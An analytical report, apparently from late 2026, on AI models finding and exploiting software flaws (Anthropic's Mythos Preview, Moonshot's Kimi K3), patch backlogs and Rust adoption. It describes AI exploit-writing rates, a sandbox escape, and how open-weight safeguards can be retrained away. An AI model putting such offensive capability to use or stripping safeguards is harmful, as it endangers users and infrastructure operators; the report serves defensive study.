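### Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

The finalists' systems were elaborate, and one had 53 components. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a much simpler method that relied on a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and told the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and either wrote a report or concluded that there was nothing to find.

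They ran many copies of the model at once. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Each copy then started on a different file, beginning with the highest-rated. Afterward, another copy filtered out reports that were wrong or trivial. In almost all cases, people took no part in the search after giving the first instruction.

Most of the flaws Carlini and colleagues describe are memory-safety vulnerabilities. They chose this type partly because a sanitizer can reliably confirm such flaws. They had earlier reported 112 flaws found by the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, to the makers of Firefox, and all 112 were real.

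About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total. They turned up the 27-year-old flaw, which lets an outsider crash the machine over the network, and several dozen lesser findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library that reads and writes video files, cost about $10,000. They found a 16-year-old flaw and others, even though researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg heavily and published whole papers on how to do it.

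Anthropic's partners reported similar gains on their own code. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its staff judged the model's false alarm rate to be lower than that of human testers.

Mythos Preview's advantage was smaller on a broader test, in which Anthropic runs each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. Opus 4.6 produced about 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest grades, while Mythos Preview produced 595, a little over twice as many. The gain in discovery thus ranges from about twofold to more than tenfold, depending on whether the model gets one quick attempt or a long search with the owner's help.

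### Why the price of the lucky run misleads

The single run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known beforehand which of the 1,000 runs would succeed.

Suppose each run costs $20 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular flaw. Finding it will take 1,000 runs on average, at a total cost of $20,000, so quoting only the $20 cost of the successful run is misleading. Even after 1,000 runs, there is a 37% chance of having missed the flaw.

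However, $20,000 overstates the average cost of finding a flaw of any kind, because the same runs also produced the several dozen other findings. If there were 36 of them, the average cost was about $550. For FFmpeg, ten findings would mean about $1,000 each. Someone who wants that particular OpenBSD flaw, or one at least as serious, has to pay for the whole search, while an attacker who can use any of several flaws pays much less.

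Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* puts the cost of finding a vulnerability worth acting on at a few thousand dollars, with no guarantee that it will be serious. This is close to the $5,000 average from DARPA's final, and $5,000 is a reasonable working value for well-tested code. Badly run searches can easily cost more. Brunson told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a model without noticing and get little of value.

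According to DARPA, companies pay bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reports of flaws. The bounties for many serious flaws would cover a $5,000 search, so those flaws are already exposed.

### From a flaw to a working attack

An attacker needs a working exploit to take control of a machine through a flaw, and writing one used to require rarer skills than finding the flaw. The change between models was far larger in writing exploits than in finding flaws.

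Carlini and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Help Net Security reports that the test consisted of five attempts at each of 50 flaws, so the success rate rose from under 1% to 72%.

Two conditions of the test limit what can be concluded from the figure of 181. Every attempt started from a flaw that somebody had already found. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, so a real attacker would need at least one more flaw. However, Carlini and colleagues report that in separate work the model combined four flaws to escape a browser's sandbox.

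In a broad test of open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. Mythos Preview also turned a known Linux flaw into an exploit that gave complete control of the machine, in under a day and for less than $2,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

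In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model found a number of memory-safety vulnerabilities that an outsider could reach over a network, but layered defenses kept it from exploiting any of them remotely. Its successful attacks on the kernel started from an ordinary user account on the machine.

The model also handled compiled programs better than Brunson's remark suggests. It reconstructed approximate source code from closed-source browsers, operating systems and phone firmware, then searched that code for vulnerabilities and checked its guesses against the original programs. Anthropic gives no costs for this work. Keeping source code secret probably slows a search down, but it is unclear by how much.

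### Did the model overstate how serious the flaws were?

The cost per serious flaw depends on who rates severity. Anthropic hired security contractors to check 198 of the model's reports before sending them to maintainers. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%.

Echo, a company that sells software supply-chain security, found much less agreement. According to Help Net Security, it compared the model's severity ratings for 27 flaws with CVE numbers against later ratings by maintainers and independent scorers. The model had overstated the severity of 13 flaws and understated one. It had rated eight as critical, and only one kept that rating. The maintainers of Temporal Server rated another of the eight "low" because an attacker would already need a privileged internal password. Source code alone doesn't show how people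 set up a program or whom they trust with access, so a model reading it can easily miss such a condition.

Much of the disagreement is about the line between "critical" and "high". The model rated 23 of the 27 flaws at one of those two levels, and Echo's totals imply that 16 of them, or 70%, stayed there. Anthropic's own larger count from May 2026 shows almost the same share. Reviewers had by then checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and judged 1,094 of those, or 69%, to be high or critical (Anthropic).

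The 89% figure is therefore too optimistic to use for planning. When false alarms are also counted, 62% of the flaws the model rated serious were both real and serious, so finding one such flaw takes about 1.6 reports. Even this may be optimistic, since Help Net Security notes that the reviewed reports were probably not a random sample. But discarding about 40% of the reports matters little when the cost of a finding has fallen by much more than that, and attackers can also make good use of flaws rated only "high".

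### When attackers get the same ability

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. A company that runs its own model can also refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. It loses that control when it releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Users can run the model privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. Defenders should therefore assume that attackers have a given capability by the time open-weight models reach it, if not earlier.

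For discovery alone, that date has arguably passed. The finalists' systems have been public since August 2025, and Trail of Bits released a version that runs on a laptop, although these systems still need access to a language model. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that many generally available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the subtlest ones.

AI took longer to exploit vulnerabilities than to find them. In the summer of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes it as the strongest open-weight model tested. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it never managed to run an attacker's code in 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript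 engine. The most capable closed models did so in 20 of the 41 on average. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these tasks or the simulated attack.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive security abilities, found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) that the gap was more in reliability than in knowledge. Kimi K3 showed a good deal of security knowledge but strayed from the task more often in long operations. Irregular thought the gap might be shrinking on some long tasks.

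Moonshot released its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to make the open release less dangerous, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws produced the following results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
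| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Cutting training data lowered the model's score by less than ten percentage points, while the rest of the new training raised it by nearly fifty. A rival open model already scored higher than the version Moonshot released. Withholding training data at one company therefore delays attackers very little, and anyone who downloads the model could try to train it on the missing material.

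The 81% can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 72% on Firefox, because the two tests used different flaws and different definitions of success. Moonshot says its model is still behind the best closed models, but those have improved since April, so it could still match Mythos Preview. If Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matches Mythos Preview, open-weight models took about seven months to catch up, from April 7 to the release of the downloadable version on November 4. If it fails on hardened targets as badly as Kimi K3 did in the summer, catching up could plausibly take another year. On these estimates, anyone who can rent enough computers would gain access to exploit-writing at the April 2026 level sometime between November 2026 and the end of 2027.

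## How quickly are the flaws fixed, and how many are attacked first?

Attackers gain little from exploits that are easy to build if maintainers have already fixed the flaws and operators have installed the fixes. Anthropic keeps the most detailed public record of this work. It uses its models to search open-source projects for flaws and counts how many of the findings have reached each stage of repair.

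### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 distinct crashes and suspected flaws that a model had produced, before any checking. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the flaws.

Anthropic sent maintainers 1,862 of the reports after an outside review and the other 3,225 without one, so some of the unreviewed reports are probably false alarms. At least 4,100 of the confirmed findings had therefore not been sent as reviewed reports. Some of those were already known, and others are waiting because Anthropic and its partners lack the capacity to report them.

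Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserved the report and patch counts from May 22. Anthropic gave the number of candidates the same day.

| | May 22 | November 2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 14,947 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3,491 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 532 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | 2,959 |

The share of reports patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and patched about 23 flaws. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 unpatched reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. The true backlog is somewhat smaller, since some reports are wrong and some projects fix flaws without announcing it.

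In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the customary 90 days for a fix, some patches had escaped its count, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason no longer applies to the May reports. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by then, about 60% of those flaws would still be unpatched after five months. (Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, which could lower that percentage.)

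Anthropic also wrote that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only patched flaws, which at the time were 75 of the 530 serious ones reported. The quickest repairs are finished first, so the average will rise as maintainers patch the harder ones.

### Why VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the result "a staggering failure".

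The 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of 7,349 findings that hides the details of each one until its disclosure period ends. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives Garrity's breakdown: 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn entries, 193 findings not yet reported, 4,866 reported and 217 fixed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares this with Anthropic's dashboard and finds that the ledger labels only 217 of the 629 patched flaws as "fixed". The reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, almost exactly Anthropic's 5,087 reports, so the other 412 patched flaws are probably still labeled as reported. The better count of patches is therefore 629. Garrity's finding that Anthropic had added only 15 fixes since September also relies on the ledger's labels, so it has the same problem.

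Garrity also misread a jump in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. The duplicates still reflect badly on Anthropic, because it had already reported many of them. In October it said it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports. After it removed duplicates and withdrawn findings, the count was 3,225, so roughly a third of those reports had wasted maintainers' time.

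The main complaint holds with either number, since even a 12% patch rate is low. Garrity is also right to question the 94.2%. That rate covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms reviewed, and it counts as valid both flaws that were already known and real bugs that the maintainers do not intend to fix. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, had raised a related objection after the May update in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He found it odd that almost none of the flaws had patches and criticized Anthropic for withholding the details.

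Neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find and fix in their own products with the same models.

### Triage is only one of the limits

Anthropic calls human triage "the rate limiting step", which explains why outside firms have reviewed only a sixth of the candidates. Maintainers have patched only an eighth of the flaws reported to them, but that depends mostly on how much time they have rather than on triage.

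Maintainers also have to triage reports after they arrive. VulnCheck lists questions that maintainers are best placed to answer, such as whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, whether somebody has already reported the flaw, and whether the project ever meant to guard against that kind of misuse. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. According to Cornelißen, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues since October 26, because of what its maintainers call an "avalanche".

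Companies that fix their own code patch flaws much faster than open-source projects do. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used one of its models to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 700 a week, which is 30 times the open-source rate. The comparison is loose, because the flaws differ and nobody has said how many companies took part. Anthropic's plausible explanation is that these companies are fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process.

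Microsoft's 2026 updates show how many flaws a well-staffed company can fix. Computer Weekly reported that the June update was the company's largest until then, and Microsoft has since broken that record repeatedly. In October it fixed more than 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, October 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, warns that such totals are a poor measure of risk, since some bugs are far easier to exploit than others. Operators may be able to install all 1,400 fixes at once, but each fix also gives attackers a change to study.

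### What happens after the upstream fix

"Upstream" is the original project, from which other software makers take their code. A fix there protects nobody until it reaches the machines in use. Agarwal, in *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery*, describes the usual route for infrastructure:

1. The project publishes a numbered release that contains the fix.
2. The company that sells the finished product builds a new version with that release.
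3. The company tests the new version for safety and for conformity with technical standards.
4. The hospital or utility installs it during a maintenance window, sometimes by sending a technician to the site.

Agarwal followed two cases from 2026 in which CISA coordinated the disclosure. In each, reviewers using AI found flaws in unfamiliar C or C++ code in less than a week, and the maintainers began committing fixes within a day of the report.

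DCMTK, a toolkit that medical imaging systems use to exchange scans, had five flaws, one of which let an outsider read records of which patients were due for imaging and when. The first fixes appeared in the public source code on May 12, and CISA's advisory followed seven weeks later. There was still no numbered release with the fixes, so CISA could only direct hospitals to a snapshot of the source code. Most hospitals cannot rebuild a scanner's software themselves.

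The other was libIEC61850, which handles control and protection messages inside electrical substations. The worst of its four flaws was a buffer overflow that an attacker could trigger without a password, in the first message of a connection. In a laboratory version without the usual defenses, it let the attacker run their own code. Fixes began to appear on May 8. The release and the advisory came 76 days later, on July 23.

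During those weeks, anyone who studied the public changes could learn about the flaws, while operators had no warning. Neither advisory reports an attack, but Agarwal cites a case where attackers probably did learn of a flaw this way. In February 2025, Ivanti, which makes network equipment, shipped what looked like a routine update. Mandiant, Google's security firm, concluded that a group linked to China had likely studied the update. The group was attacking unpatched devices by mid-March, weeks before Ivanti published its warning.

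### How long operators take

The credit rating agency Moody's found that organizations took a median of 87 days after disclosure to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using, and 107 days to patch others, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). Both are well above the 30 to 60 days that CERT-EU gives as normal for large organizations. Moody's data are from February 2026, before the surge in flaws found by AI, so the current figures could be better or worse.

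Separate measurements for infrastructure operators are hard to find, but the extra steps Agarwal describes suggest that these operators take longer than the median. If the substation operators took a median of 87 days from July 23, half of them would still have been exposed on October 18, 163 days after the first fix became public. This estimate excludes the time equipment makers needed to build and test their own updates.

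*Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that at 1,293 firms, between 86% and 97% of the unrepaired serious flaws were more than 90 days old. This shows that many firms have a group of flaws they are not getting around to, but it does not show how long firms usually take to fix a flaw, because it leaves out the flaws they have already repaired. A firm that repairs 95 of 100 flaws within a week and never touches the other five will, after three months, have only old flaws left.

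Attackers are much quicker than defenders. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports the security company Rapid7's finding that attackers exploited serious flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) describes a case in which an attacker had a working exploit nine hours after disclosure. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* reports that Mandiant's average for 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch came out. The averages differ because the firms looked at different sets of attacks, and both averages cover only flaws that were attacked. When attacks come before the patch, installing it faster shortens the exposure but cannot prevent the first break-ins.

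### How many flaws attackers use

Most published flaws are not known to have been exploited. By November 13, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. About 1.4% of the 2026 CVEs had been exploited, a share that has stayed steady (Cornelißen 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth in CVEs to AI-assisted searching.

Even if the share of flaws that are exploited stays the same, doubling the total number of flaws doubles the number exploited, from about 700 to about 1,400. CISA's shorter list of exploited flaws grew by 324 entries in 2026 up to November 27, compared with 224 for 2025, an increase of 45% (KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026)). Attacks are therefore increasing, though perhaps more slowly than discoveries.

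Even the 1.4% figure needs careful interpretation. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited vulnerabilities, avoids dividing the number of exploited flaws by the total published. More organizations can now issue CVE numbers, so the total would have grown even if software had become no less safe. Attackers have also had little time to exploit flaws published this autumn.

The share is even lower for Anthropic's findings. Garrity traced 442 CVEs to the company and found that attackers had used two of them, or 0.45%. At the general rate of 1.4%, about six would be expected, though the difference could be partly luck. One of the two, in the publishing program Ghost, is a database injection flaw, which is unrelated to memory safety. Garrity concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But defenders found these flaws first and usually disclosed them along with a fix, so the low share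 is weak evidence of what would happen if attackers found some of the other 37,000 candidates themselves.

### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, many website owners feared that attackers would exploit flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, on a very large scale before sites were patched. On October 21, PHP's developers shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, October 2026, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*). Word of the flaws had leaked before the fixes were ready. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, December 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). A Moody's commentary in Actuarial Post's *PHP2Shell* treated the episode as a sign of how AI could speed up both discovery and attack.

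By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks (SC Media UK, October 2026, in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). The episode shows that a flaw in very widely used software doesn't always lead to disaster, at least when the fix is ready within days and users are paying attention. A news site can restrict access for a day while its staff install an update, but infrastructure operators have fewer options because equipment such as a substation has to keep running.

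### What a low exploited share leaves out

The low share shows that attackers already have more published flaws than they use. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) finds that real attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws with a large impact. Patching those first removes much more risk than patching in order of date. Because attacks are concentrated this way, doubling the number of known flaws need not double the damage. Rapid7 saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter.

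The tiny percentage of flaws that are exploited can still leave most organizations exposed, because an attacker needs only one way in. Moody's found that 60% of organizations had at least one known exploited flaw visible from the internet at some point in 2025, according to SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows*. In any given month, nearly 40% had one that was more than 45 days old.

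The 1.4% also covers only attacks that somebody noticed and traced to a particular flaw. If defenders detect half of the flaws that attackers use, the true share is 2.8%, and if they detect a tenth, it is 14%. Nobody knows the detection rate. Spies have good reason to hide their attacks, and a small utility may keep no records that would reveal an intrusion. Mandiant's figure of minus seven days indicates that attackers regularly use flaws before defenders know about them, and a flaw that stays secret is never counted.

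### Can AI speed up the slow stages?

On October 8, Anthropic opened OSS Scanner, a free service that skips the triage queue by sending a model's reports straight to maintainers who sign up. Each report explains how to reproduce the flaw and, when possible, how to fix it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company took this approach because it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity".

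The quality of these reports depends on who judges them. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which professional security testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better, especially when a working exploit lets an engineer confirm the flaw at once. According to VulnCheck, however, curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. The testers looked only at findings rated serious, which may partly explain the difference. The curl developers also know which misuse their program is supposed to withstand, and their code has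 had years of close inspection, so fewer serious flaws may be left in it.

Direct reports save Anthropic's reviewers time by leaving the checking to maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified serious reports, so the service is least useful to the overloaded projects where most of the delay occurs. Unreviewed reports also have no 90-day deadline, which reduces the strain on volunteers but removes some of the pressure to act.

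Checking findings carefully before reporting them may do more to raise the patch rate. Cornelißen's own AI-assisted project has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. That is eight reports per project, close to Anthropic's average of 7.5, so the number of reports alone does not explain the difference in patch rates. Cornelißen credits cross-checking every finding and attaching reproducible evidence, but with only 15 projects, the choice of projects could matter just as much.

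AI can also write the patches, as it did in the AI Cyber Challenge, but someone who knows the program still has to review each one. Funding could pay for some of that review. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)). If the whole fund went to the 4,458 unpatched reports, each would get about $7,900, more than the $5,000 it costs to find a flaw in well-tested code. If it were divided among all 37,966 candidates, each would get about $920.

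Faster patches would have made almost no difference in the two CISA cases, where maintainers had started on the fixes within a day. For the substation library, the first public fix came 76 days before an installable release. Agarwal suggests publishing an interim warning as soon as a fix becomes public, and using purchase contracts to require suppliers to track the outside code in their products and say which products a flaw affects. AI could probably help with the tracking and some of the testing, but it can't shorten the wait until the substation can safely be switched off. Experts interviewed by Axios expect a gap during the next two to three years, when attackers have begun to automate but defenders do not yet see gains from AI.

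## How fast has code moved to memory-safe languages so far?

Hospitals and substations repeat the slow sequence of fix, release, test and installation for every new flaw. Memory-safe code spares them most of this for memory errors, but only where somebody has replaced the old code or chosen Rust for the new. How far this has gone depends on whether the measure is the share of new code, of all code, or of vulnerabilities, and people often quote a figure without saying which they mean.

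Suppose a project has 10 million lines of C, and its developers write all new code in Rust, at 500,000 lines a year, without changing the C. After a year, Rust makes up 100% of the new code but less than 5% of all code. Memory errors may have fallen sharply as a share of the vulnerabilities found if people were finding flaws mostly in new code, or barely fallen if they were finding them mostly in old code. The project could truthfully report any of these results. An attacker using AI could still search all 10 million lines of C for flaws.

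### Android

The fullest record comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. Memory-safety flaws made up about 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019, according to a chart in Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026). Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share first fell below 20% in 2025.

The share of memory-safety flaws can fall without their number falling, if other kinds of flaw become more common. At 76%, there are about 3.2 memory-safety flaws for every flaw of another kind, and at 20% there is one for every four. Memory-safety flaws therefore fell by 92% if the number of other flaws stayed the same, and by 84% if it doubled. Both are large improvements, but they cover only flaws that people found before models such as Mythos Preview could search old code at low cost. A thorough AI search of Android's older C++ could push the share up again.

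To measure new code, Vander Stoep charts lines added minus lines deleted in the part of Android that Google writes itself. Until 2022, C++ grew far more than Rust. By 2024 the two were growing by about the same amount, and in the first three quarters of 2025 Rust accounted for slightly more than half of the net growth, leaving out Java and Kotlin, which Android uses for other jobs.

However, Google's own C++ code in Android was still growing. The chart subtracts deletions, so its positive figure for 2025 means that Google's engineers added more C++ than they removed between January and September. The chart excludes code from outside projects and phone makers, and that code may have grown or shrunk. Google deliberately leaves mature C++ in place because it expects flaws in that code to become rarer with age.

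Rust's share of all Android code is harder to estimate, because Vander Stoep gives no total for C and C++. Android has about 5 million lines of Rust, about 4% of them in unsafe blocks. Rust would make up 20% of the code in the three languages if Android had 20 million lines of C and C++, and 10% if it had 45 million.

One common worry about a new language is that it will slow developers down. Google found the reverse when it compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size:

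- Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions.
- They spent about 25% less time in review.
- Among medium and large changes, developers had to roll back Rust ones about a quarter as often. (A rollback withdraws a change after it has gone in, usually because it broke something.)

Google limited the comparison to its own Android developers, many of whom write both languages, which rules out some obvious explanations for the gap. But it did not assign the work at random. If developers use Rust more for new components and C++ more for changes to old, tangled ones, part of the gap comes from the task rather than the language. Rust's advantage in review time also grew a lot between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep attributes to the team's growing experience, so a supplier new to Rust should expect a smaller one at first. All these figures are about writing and changing code, and they provide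 little evidence about the cost of rewriting a working C++ component that nobody otherwise needed to change.

### Linux, at 0.39%

The Linux kernel has moved much less. Version 7.3 contains 120,019 lines of Rust, according to Botmonster Tech. Open Source For You's *Linux Kernel Heads Past 40.98M Lines With 7.3-rc1* puts the first test version of that release at 30.9 million lines of code, so Rust makes up 0.39% of the code.

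Even the 0.39% figure overstates the kernel's own use of Rust. More than half of the Rust lines belong to outside libraries that the developers copied into the kernel's source, chiefly one called syn. *Rust for Linux* (Ojeda, 2025), a talk by the leader of the project that brings Rust to the kernel, describes syn as a compiler plug-in. It therefore runs while the kernel is being built and never on the finished machine. The kernel's own Rust comes to about 56,000 lines, or 0.18%.

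Rust makes up a larger share of the Linux kernel's recent growth than of the kernel as a whole. From version 6.17 to 6.18, the kernel gained about 90,000 lines of C and 13,000 of Rust by daroc's count, which excludes C header files. Rust therefore accounted for about one-eighth of the combined growth. The next release added 53,000 lines of Rust, but most of them came from syn, a library for parsing Rust code.

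### What the Linux rate would mean for replacement

Rust entered the Linux kernel with version 6.1 in December 2022 (System Knowledge, *Rust in the Linux Kernel*). Version 7.3 came out on October 18, 2026 (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*). Over those three years and ten months, the amount of Rust in the kernel grew 24.6-fold, from about 4,900 lines to 120,019, an average increase of roughly 30,000 lines a year.

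The kernel also has about 29 million lines of C and assembly. If each new line of Rust had replaced one of those, and nobody wrote any more C, the job would take this long at a constant rate:

| Rust counted | Lines a year | Years to replace 29 million lines |
|---|---|---|
| All Rust, since version 6.1 | 30,000 | 970 |
| The kernel's own Rust, since 6.1 | 14,600 at most | 2,000 |
| The kernel's own Rust, since 6.18 in late 2025 | 23,000 | 1,300 |

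The last row is only approximate because it compares counts from two different sources. The figures also assume that one line of Rust replaces one line of C, which is unfavorable to Rust. One participant in the discussion under daroc's counts said that a Rust version is often half the length of the C version or less, though code that mainly connects Rust to C can be longer. Halving every figure in the last column still leaves about 500 to 1,000 years.

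Meanwhile, people are still adding C to the Linux kernel. Counts by CISA and sk imply that the kernel's memory-unsafe code grew by about 1.7 million lines a year between 2024 and 2026, nearly 60 times as fast as its Rust code. In the run-up to version 7.4, the kernel gained about 481,000 lines of code of all kinds, going by the total on Slashdot. That is four times the amount of Rust in 7.3. Some of this growth is harmless, though none of it reduces the existing memory-unsafe code. About a third of the patch for 7.3's first test version was code and hardware definitions for AMD graphics chips, according to Techzine.

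A constant rate may be the wrong assumption, since Rust started from almost nothing. It grew 24.6-fold in three years and ten months, or 2.3-fold a year, and at that pace it would match today's amount of C in 2033. In December 2025, Ojeda reported that the kernel's own Rust had more than quadrupled in a year. Another participant in the discussion where daroc posted counts jokingly fitted an exponential to a separate set of counts and predicted 5% Rust by version 7.5 and 113% by 7.11.

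Growth since then looks closer to linear. If the kernel's own Rust quadrupled to reach the 36,000 lines that daroc found in version 6.18, it grew by about 27,000 lines that year. In the next ten and a half months it grew by another 20,000, to 56,000. That is nearly the same number of lines per month, even though the base was four times as large. Ten months is a short period, and a rule that new drivers must be in Rust could accelerate growth again. For now, a forecast based on the early doubling is hard to justify.

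### Why the kernel's developers are not replacing the C

The replacement calculation is only an illustration, because the developers do not plan to rewrite the whole kernel. Slashdot's *Rust Will Save Linux From AI, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman* reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, expects new drivers and subsystems to use Rust increasingly but does not propose a full rewrite.

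The Linux kernel's policy on new code is getting stricter. In December 2025 the graphics subsystem was about a year away from refusing new drivers in C, according to a report quoted in patrick_g's *No resistance to change?* (2025). By July 2026 Kroah-Hartman said that some subsystems would accept new drivers only in Rust, according to Slashdot's *Rust Will Help Linux Succeed and Makes Coding Fun, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman* (2026). Drivers make up most of the kernel, so such rules could eventually change the language of most new code.

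Kroah-Hartman also described one case in which Rust is replacing existing C code. Binder, the part of the kernel that passes messages between programs on Android phones, now exists in both languages, and he said the C version "will go away soon". Line counts are a poor measure of this change's value, because Binder is a small part of the kernel's code but billions of phones depend on it. Replacing a rarely used sound card driver of similar size would add as much to the line count but protect very few people.

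Limited compiler support is slowing the adoption of Rust in the central parts of the Linux kernel. The standard Rust compiler does not support every type of processor that Linux runs on. An optional driver can be left out on machines where Rust does not work, but a central feature has to work everywhere. In the same discussion as daroc's counts, Ojeda explained that maintainers could write such a feature in Rust today only if they also kept a version in C. Two projects are trying to make Rust work on the older processors through GCC, a compiler that already supports them. Even when one of the projects is ready, Ojeda expects kernel developers to wait until distributions include it. Uncommon processors are probably used more in industrial equipment than in data centers, so infrastructure may be among the last places to benefit.

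Other basic Linux software follows a similar policy. *Systemd Wants Rust in, But its Core Will Have to Wait* (Rudra, 2026) reports that systemd, which starts and supervises the other programs on most distributions, now accepts new programs in Rust, but that its developers are not porting the existing C. Git, the tool most programmers use to track changes in code, will require Rust from version 3.0, which has no release date. So far its developers have moved one small subsystem to Rust.

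### Ubuntu's basic commands

Ubuntu, a widely used Linux distribution, has replaced working C code with Rust in its core utilities, the small programs behind commands such as cp, mv and rm, which copy, move and delete files. Botmonster Tech reports that version 25.10, released in October 2025, switched most of these utilities to Rust, and version 26.10 switched the last three a year later.

The switch was that fast because the Rust versions already existed. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, took them from an open-source project called uutils, so the year covers adopting and testing the programs but not writing them.

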